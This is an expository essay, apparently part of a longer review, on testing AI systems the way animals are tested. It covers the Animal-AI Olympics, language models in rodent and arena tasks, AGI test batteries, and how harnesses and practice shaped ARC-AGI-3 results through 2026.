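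Testing an agent in simulation removes two old problems, because the food has no smell and no experimenter is present to give Clever Hans cues, but it adds others. The agent may fail because it steers badly around a wall, whereas an ape only has to point at a cup. An ape that guesses between two cups is right half the time, but an agent can take countless paths, so researchers have to run programs that move at random to estimate how often it would succeed by chance. Apes have also handled solid objects all their lives, while an agent's experience of them depends entirely on its training and may differ completely from another agent's.

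### The Animal-AI Olympics

Before the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, Matthew Crosby, one of its organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that an animal will often solve a problem in a place it has never seen, while an AI trained for one task "just fails to behave" in a new one. The competition tested this with 300 problems, almost all adapted from animal research, each in three variants, for a total of 900 tasks. Entrants knew every object that could appear and could train their agents however they liked, but the organisers kept all the problems hidden until the end.

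Developers submitted 61 agents. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The winner was called Trrrrr and the runner-up ironbar.

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues then turned 40 of the tasks, four from each category, into an online game for children aged six to ten. They compared 52 children with 30 of the agents. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, counting ties as half. It would be 50% if the two groups were equally good.

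| Category | What the agent has to do | Chance that an agent outscored a child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward | 43% |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get round walls, some of them transparent | 3% |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Work out where unseen food must be | 13% |
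| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier problems in new colours | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence | Find food that has moved out of sight | 5% |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger number of rewards | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use objects as tools | 25% |

The groups did not differ significantly in the first two categories, which suggests that the agents could steer and had learned to seek food. Trouble with the controls is therefore a less likely explanation for their failures at obstacles. But the groups were similar partly because the researchers excluded any participant that failed two of the four food retrieval tasks, which removed 24 agents and seven children. In the tool-use category, the agents' scores were closer to the children's mainly because both groups did badly.

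The agents' mistakes are more informative than their average scores. They did much worse at simply reaching food when the walls and floor had unfamiliar colours. Trrrrr could get food from inside a Y-shaped barrier when it started outside, but failed when it started inside and the food was outside. An agent with a general ability to go round barriers should manage both. In one hidden-object task, ironbar succeeded while the average child did poorly, but it did worse than the average child on two others in which the food could be behind any of several barriers. It may have had a habit that happened to suit the first layout.

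The children's scores also raise doubts about what the tasks measure. Older children did not do significantly better than younger ones, but the study included only seven six-year-olds and could easily have missed a difference. A statistical method sorted the children into two groups by their results, and the groups differed in how often they played video games with a joystick. Some of the variation in scores therefore probably reflects skill at games. The children also had twice as much time as the agents for each task.

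All of these agents date from 2019, and Voudouris and colleagues later ran newer ones on the full 900 tasks. Dreamer-v3, a learning system that had done very well in Minecraft, would have come 25th out of 64, although it had practised on one variant of every problem, which the original entrants could not do. A program with a few hand-written rules, such as heading for visible food and turning when stuck, would have come 27th.

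The hand-written program was also competitive in the "internal modelling" category, which is supposed to require keeping a plan in mind while the lights are off. But the lights come back on, so a program can apparently do well without a plan. This weakness might have gone unnoticed without a simple program for comparison.

### Language models in the arena

Large language models learn mainly from text, so they need a different way to take part. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three of them the same 40 tasks the children had played. A harness, the software that connects a model to a task, sent the model a picture and its current score. The model replied with commands such as "go forward 10" or "turn 90 degrees". Unlike an animal, it also received written instructions explaining the food, the dangers and the controls.

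Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, solved some tasks in the first two categories and very few in the later ones. The children did clearly better overall. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no notable difference.

The harness probably caused some of the failures. A model received a new picture only after finishing a movement, so one that turned halfway round could turn past food at its side without seeing it. Models often aimed slightly off, missed the food and had to turn back. They could send at most 30 sets of commands per trial, while the children and the competition agents could adjust their course at every step. The study shows that, with these controls, the models performed worse than children, but it does not establish how much of the gap came from poor physical reasoning.

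### Mice, mazes and text

A newer comparison, *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), rebuilt nine rodent experiments as maps made of text characters instead of pictures and gave them to 13 models. The models received the same general instructions for every task, including advice to repeat whatever brought reward, but had to discover each goal themselves. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 86.7% of trials, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38% for a program that acted at random.

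This does not show that the model is better than a mouse at these problems, because no rodent took the text version. Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published learning curves, converting measures such as the number of errors into a success rate, and describes the results as rough reference points.

The model's figure is also on the high side, because each model saw every task in three formats and the headline score uses the best format for each task. Picking the best of three raises a score even when the format makes no difference. Opus 4.7 had ten trials per task in each format, and a model with a true success rate of 50% in every format would average 63% under the same conditions. Using only the standard overhead map lowers scores by about 5 to 15 points, which could put even Opus 4.7 below the rodents.

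Some tasks lost their main difficulty when they were converted to text. In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden below the surface, and later uses landmarks around the room to find it again. The text version marks the platform with a symbol on the map, so a simple route-finding program that looks for the symbol succeeds every time, with no memory of the place.

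The radial maze, which tests memory for arms already visited, is better evidence of progress. In this version, four of the eight arms contain food. Opus 4.7 succeeded on every trial, while the best of the smaller, freely downloadable models succeeded on 10%. But the simulated maze has no explicit penalty for returning to an empty arm, so it may require less memory than the original.

Most of the leading models did badly at the shuttle box, a task that seems much simpler. In the animal version, a signal warns a rat that a shock is coming, and the rat learns to run to the other side of the box. Most of the proprietary models succeeded on only 10% to 40% of trials, although a freely downloadable model reached 95% and a basic learning program reached 100%. Bugaud suggests that the leading models act too cautiously at first. The punishment also differs, because the models receive only a negative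 number instead of a painful shock.

The harness mattered here too. When Bugaud varied how much history one model received, how it was instructed to reason and how many moves it made at a time, its success rate ranged from 20% to 57%. With only 15 trials per task, some of that range is due to chance, but the comparison is still between a mouse and a model with a particular harness.

A model may fail a picture-based animal test only because it misread the picture. According to *BabyVision* (2026), the best model tested was about 20% behind six-year-olds on basic visual tasks such as tracking and telling shapes apart.

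### Testing a machine like an animal

Comparative psychologists can offer AI researchers guidance on choosing tests as well as the tasks themselves. In their essay describing dogs that followed a container instead of the hidden reward, Voudouris and colleagues warn that the wrong test can make a machine look more or less capable than it is.

Language models have struggled to add large numbers partly because they process text in chunks called tokens rather than as individual digits. A common number such as 100 may be a single token. When researchers reduced this problem, the models became much better at arithmetic. Image-recognition tests can instead overstate ability. Systems can match or beat people at naming objects, but changes too small for a person to notice can make them fail, which suggests that they rely on surface features such as texture.

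Melanie Mitchell, who described the experiments with infants and puppets, sets out six principles in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS AI conference.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Watch for your own human-centred assumptions | A monkey that seems to smile is terrified |
| Doubt every explanation and test the alternatives | Infants' choice of puppet changed when critics moved a bounce |
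| Vary the problems | With a reordered alphabet, people still solved letter puzzles, but GPT models did much worse |
| Investigate how the subject succeeds | A model can give a right answer while stating a wrong rule |
| Separate competence from performance | An infant may remember a hidden toy but be unable to organise a search |
| Study failures and publish negative results | GPT-4 made more errors when the right answer was an unusual string of text |

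These principles can conflict. Adding too many controls may make a test too awkward for the subject, while removing too many obstacles may remove the problem itself, as with the visible platform. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), whose work Mitchell draws on, recommend in *Position* that researchers design controls with an adversarial attitude and also adapt tests to the subject. They also suggest the word "functional" for behaviour that looks like an ability when the mechanism is unknown. For instance, meerkats that give injured prey to their young are "functionally" teaching, whether or not they understand what the pups know.

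### How a control changes the answer

Rane and colleagues applied their advice to transitive inference, the reasoning that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Researchers have studied it in animals from rats to wasps. The draft of *Position* reports several tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the first three below, the prompt listed six comparisons linking seven items, and the model had to say which of two items was bigger.

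| What the model had to work with | Correct |
|---|---|
| Animals, listed in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings, in a stated order | 92% |
| Animals, listed in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Unrelated words, with the order learned from feedback | 40% |

GPT-4o could have achieved its almost perfect accuracy on the first test without making transitive inferences from the list, because it had already learned about animal sizes in training. The random strings removed that shortcut, and accuracy fell only slightly, so the model must usually have been able to use the stated order. Accuracy dropped much further when the list contradicted the animals' real sizes, evidently because what the model had learned about animals interfered with its reasoning.

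The last test follows the usual animal procedure. In each trial, GPT-4o was shown two words, chose one and was told whether it was correct. A was always right against B, B against C, and so on up to G. The model learned each pair within three to five trials. The researchers then tested it on new pairs, such as B and F. They left out A and G because A had always been right and G always wrong, so a subject could answer any pair containing either one from memory. B and F had each been right in one pair and wrong in another. The model scored 40% on the new pairs, which the researchers treat as roughly chance.

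GPT-4o could usually combine comparisons when the prompt stated them, but it did not work out an order from feedback. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the model lacks a general ability to make transitive inferences.

Animals may also pass the feedback test without reasoning about order. *Position* notes that some theories explain their success by learned associations and others by rules. If a pigeon succeeds because it associates B with reward more strongly than F, the feedback test measures a different ability from a test that presents the comparisons as a written list. A model could then fail the feedback test and still be better than the pigeon at reasoning about order.

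### What does a shared environment compare?

The arena gives every participant the same objects, physics and scoring rule, which most comparisons between species cannot offer. So far, though, researchers have used it to compare machines with children, not with crows or apes. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with other animals remain indirect, because the animals took physical versions of the tasks. They suggest testing animals with joysticks, touchscreens or real copies of the arena. Chimpanzees have explored a virtual landscape by touchscreen, but it used different software, and the researchers who built it did not test machines in it.

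Even with a perfect copy of an animal test, machines and animals would differ in motivation. An experimenter can make a rat hungry but cannot give it a new appetite, whereas a developer can choose what an agent is rewarded for. Trrrrr's developer rewarded it for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps, which are often useful in the arena. The competition allowed this, but part of the agent's success came from a person's decision about what to reward, which in animals is shaped by evolution.

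The agent's body causes a similar difficulty. In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) argue that a rolling ball is too unlike an animal, so they built a version with a four-legged agent that has to learn to walk. This version can test control of a body, which the original leaves out, but the agent can also fail a reasoning problem because it falls over.

Researchers can reduce the effect of problems such as poor steering or weak motivation by comparing each participant with itself. They could ask a child, a crow and an AI agent to fetch food by the same route twice, once with the food visible throughout and once with it hidden partway through. Poor steering or weak motivation should lower both scores. If a participant does worse only when the food is hidden, it probably has difficulty keeping track of what it cannot see. The size of the drop in score would still depend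 on how hard the food was to see and how long it stayed hidden, so researchers would need to vary both before comparing the child with the crow or the agent.

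## Does testing AI for general intelligence meet the same difficulties?

Most tests of general intelligence in AI start from human abilities. Language models can read instructions, so researchers can give them questions written for people. This removes one obstacle that animal researchers face, but categories that psychologists derived from human test scores may not suit a machine.

### Batteries modelled on people

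*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities based on decades of test scores. The areas include mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%.

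GPT-5's total combines very uneven scores. It earned full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from new experience. The total therefore depends on the weight given to each area, as it does for species that are good at social tasks and poor at physical ones. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 44%.

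Human categories of ability reflect which scores rise and fall together among people, and those groupings may differ in machines. A model that can take in a very long text at once can use that capacity in place of long-term memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds can give a false impression of generality. Speed on mental tasks is a fairly stable trait in a person, but a model answers faster on better hardware. Even in great apes, which are far closer to humans than any machine is, Bohn's team did not find the clusters they expected.

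Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring progress towards AGI also lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Under its protocol, researchers test a system on held-out tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and then see where the system falls within the range of human scores. The result is a profile, so nobody has to choose weights. But a task that depends on working memory in adults may not depend on it in a model that can reread the whole problem. Researchers would have to check this for each kind of system, just as they would for each species.

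Both schemes suit the question of whether AI can do what people do. They are less suited to finding abilities that people lack.

### Do AI scores rise and fall together?

AI models' scores on different tasks correlate much more strongly than animals' scores do. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found one factor that explained 85% of the variance in their scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did. As with chimpanzees, whether researchers find a single general factor depends partly on the tasks and analysis they choose.

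More recent scores show the same tendency. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for models from June to November 2026 on tests including ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. Nineteen models have scores on both, and their rankings on the two correlate at about 0.89.

These models are not independent subjects, though. Eight companies made them, and 11 of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Models from the same company are related, somewhat like the sibling ravens, and different companies train on overlapping text and use similar designs. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so release date can strengthen the correlations, as age did among the rhesus macaques. A common factor may mostly reflect how much computing power and data went into each model. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the factor and model size.

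A strong correlation is also a poor guide to what a particular model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles and 7.8% on the games. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Gemini 4 Argon scored slightly lower on the puzzles, at 91.3%, but scored 49.8% on the games with the same standard harness.

### What happened to the grid puzzles

François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 with the paper that defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test uses puzzles that developers have not seen.

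The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of simple operations. In 2024, the best entry reached 53.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with rules that require several steps. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the earlier test. ARC Prize (2025) reports that, at the launch, language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and the public reasoning systems scored in single digits. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

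The Foundation thinks practice explains some of the progress on both tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the games, describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model could have trained on such a wide range of puzzles that hardly anything in the hidden test would be new to it. The Foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not.

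Gemini 3 Deep Think must have met material about ARC in training. It received grids as arrays of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, but in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the ARC puzzles do. This does not show how many of its correct answers depended on that material. The apes in Leipzig raise a similar doubt because they have been tested so often.

### Games without instructions

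ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, is much closer to a flexible test than the puzzles are. It has 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though most games allow only some of these actions. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but the model has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there.

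Several features of the games address problems from animal research. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, containment and bouncing. The controls are simple. Random play should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so guessing helps far less than it does in a two-cup task. An easy first level teaches the player how the game works, and random play can beat some first levels more often than that.

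The designers also tested whether two games were different. If one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Animal researchers have no comparable test for deciding whether a new problem differs from an old one.

Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private, for a competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use mechanics that the public ones lack. This makes them a stricter test of transfer than most animal studies, which hold out only new colours or shapes. To show why public games are useless for measuring progress, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves. The invented greys, with one inherited routine for each listed task, would get their perfect scores in much the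 same way.

### Scoring by actions

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

S = (h/a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the model's number of actions. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first four and fails the fifth gets 67%.

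A model that beats the baseline on a level can score slightly more than 100%, which can make up for slower levels in the same game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the maximum as 115%, but its formula squares a ratio of up to 1.15, which allows 132%. Either way, the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

The total therefore depends on efficiency as well as on how many games are solved. A system could score 62.7% by solving about 63% of the games as efficiently as people do and scoring zero on the rest, or by finishing every game but using about 26% more actions than people need on each level (1/√0.627 = 1.26).

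This system counts only moves that affect the game, so a player is not penalized for thinking. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much experience a player needs, which Harlow also measured by counting trials. The count does not measure how much computation the player needs.

A typical participant would fail some games and score below 100%, although ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that "Humans score 100%". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it if at least two completed every level. Games that too few people could finish went back to the designers. The number h is the median for those who completed the level, so it excludes people who got stuck. A model's score near 100% is therefore more impressive than it would be if a typical person scored 100%.

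Motivation was a problem even with people. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Some rushed through the games and abandoned difficult ones to look for easy ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the payments. The Foundation excluded those sessions. As with pheasants, the subjects who remain after unmotivated ones are excluded may differ from the rest in ability as well as effort.

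### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models, with 0.50%. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of these two models on public games to find out why they scored so low.

The models usually noticed what a single action did but could not turn it into a rule for the whole game. Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should use them to copy a target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. They were attending to the wrong part of the problem, as a dog does when it follows the container instead of the hidden reward.

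But by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness. It scored 99.9% with a harness based on features that OpenAI provides for its own models, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
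| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra was also efficient. In a run with OpenAI's features that scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games, and acknowledges that this was wrong for frontier models. Once these models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

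The run also cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while people cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of the human figure is payment for their time, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much work a brain and a computer each do. Still, a model can match people in the number of actions while costing far more to run.

### The harness as a contextual variable

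The harness looks like a clear example of a contextual variable, because changing it can raise the same model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But part of its effect may reflect the ability being tested.

The standard harness passes on only the notes a model keeps and discards its hidden reasoning after each move. OpenAI's features preserve that reasoning and compress older material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with its own notes, so on this view selecting what to keep is part of the test. But people do not lose every thought after pressing a key, so a harness with OpenAI's features is closer to human conditions when a model is compared with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because they all work under the same rules.

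OpenAI had already raised this objection in July. Its post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. Sol's low official score had puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The low score on simple games was partly a result of the test conditions, and it was a poor guide to what the model could do elsewhere.

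The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's new score of 38.3% on the public games with its official 7.8% on the hidden games, which are harder. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games under the usual conditions, so the new settings roughly tripled its score rather than multiplying it by five. The claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5 also compares scores from different sets of games, because Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the hidden ones.

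Bitterman's contextual variables can interact, and the harness does too. Developers can choose how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra does before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but by about three with the provider's. A researcher who tried only the standard harness would conclude that these games require a lot of reasoning on every move. The model also did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

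The harness can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. In ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100%, and Fable has 97.7%. The ranking of rats and monkeys on learning sets also changed when researchers replaced objects with smells.

Other harnesses add knowledge of the test as well as memory. Researchers at Duke University developed one using three public games and then tried it on the rest. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and use the controls. The difference between the two games suggests that the harness contained strategies that happened to suit some games.

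Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan moves. Claude models reached about 99% on the public games this way. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model and kept the better result, so the figure combines results from more than one model and attempt. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which an openly available model recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The entry scored 75.56% without internet access or any training on the test games. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices rather than any single component.

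Chollet responded to the dispute by allowing general settings that any customer can use and excluding harnesses that were made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. This resembles the distinction between training an animal to use the apparatus and teaching it the rule. Chollet's distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply, since a company could develop a general memory feature partly to help with games like these and still make it available to everyone.

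### Right answers from the wrong rule

A player can sometimes win a level without understanding how it works. In one replay, Opus 4.7 beat the first level of a game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing shapes into matching places. The model kept its mistaken belief, began clicking on every target and never recovered. Because the levels of each game build on one another, they can reveal an error that a single puzzle would not reveal.

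ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles based on ideas such as inside and outside or same and different, allows a more direct check. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked people and leading models of the time to solve the puzzles and state the rules they used. When the grids were given as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did and relied more on surface features. When the grids were given as pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although they still often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it.

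Judging by accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the ideas in one format and could underestimate it in the other. Mitchell's advice to investigate how a subject succeeds is meant to catch such errors. But the rule a model states may not be the one it used. A new puzzle on which the two rules give different answers would be better evidence, and it would also work with pigeons, which can't state a rule.

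The replays of GPT-6 Astra give some reason to think it had learned the games' real rules. It wrote its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves, and it carried what it learned from level to level. In a separate setup that let it run code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting and for predicting how guards would move. That run is a poor comparison with people because they had no such tools, not even a notepad.

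### What the Foundation says 100% leaves open

ARC Prize calls the September result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games have a narrow format. Nothing happens until the player moves, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal. An animal faces a more open problem when it looks for food in a changing environment or decides what is worth doing.

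The top models have also reached the maximum, so the games can no longer distinguish between them under those conditions, just as the cylinder task cannot distinguish between great apes. According to Faisal, the Foundation's 4 December 2026 results include a plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The new test is meant to measure whether AI can both create new ideas and apply known ones.

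Replacing a test once machines pass it has a drawback. The Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and aims to measure the gap that remains. This helps find weaknesses, but machines will start with a low score on each new test, whatever else they can do. Similarly, a comparative psychologist who kept only the tasks that apes pass and crows fail would learn where crows are weak, but could not use the crows' average score to judge their intelligence.

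### How machines differ from animals as subjects

Researchers can copy and reset a model, which solves one of the hardest problems in testing responses to novelty. Unlike a parrot, a model can make a first attempt at the same problem a hundred times, with no memory of the other attempts, and researchers can change one feature of the game or the harness each time. They could run Bitterman's full set of 625 combinations on a model, which would be impossible with fish.

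However, a hundred runs of one model still test only one subject. They measure how consistent that model is, but not how models in general behave. If the model always acts the same way, its scores don't vary, and like the invented reds, it can be highly capable and still provide no evidence about g.

Cost also limits testing. A single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. To control the cost, the Foundation stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human median number of actions. Although models do not get full or bored, one that learns slowly can still run out of chances, like an animal whose session ends too early.

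Repeated testing also gradually makes a hidden test less useful. Any company whose model is tested on the semi-private games could in principle record them, so the Foundation keeps another 55 games for the competition. Even scores alone reveal some information about the test. Teams made 98,208 submissions to the two 2026 competitions, and a team that tries many versions and keeps the best one will benefit partly from luck. Basing the final rankings on a separate hidden set reduces this advantage.

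Training is the other large difference. A wild-caught cockatoo has not prepared for the experiment, though nobody knows everything it has learned. A model may have read about the test, practised on thousands of imitations or learned from records of other models taking it. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games prevent a model from memorising their solutions, but the format has been public since July 2025, when the Foundation released three games for a preview competition. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the later improvement came from practice on similar games and how much from broader progress.

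In principle, this would be easier to find out for a model than for an animal. A developer can search a model's training data for games that resemble the test, or train two versions of the model, only one of them with such games, and compare their scores on the hidden set. Researchers did something similar when they gave only some grackles reversal training before testing them on the puzzle box. But researchers can control an animal's experience only from the day they start keeping it, and the animal can refuse to take part.
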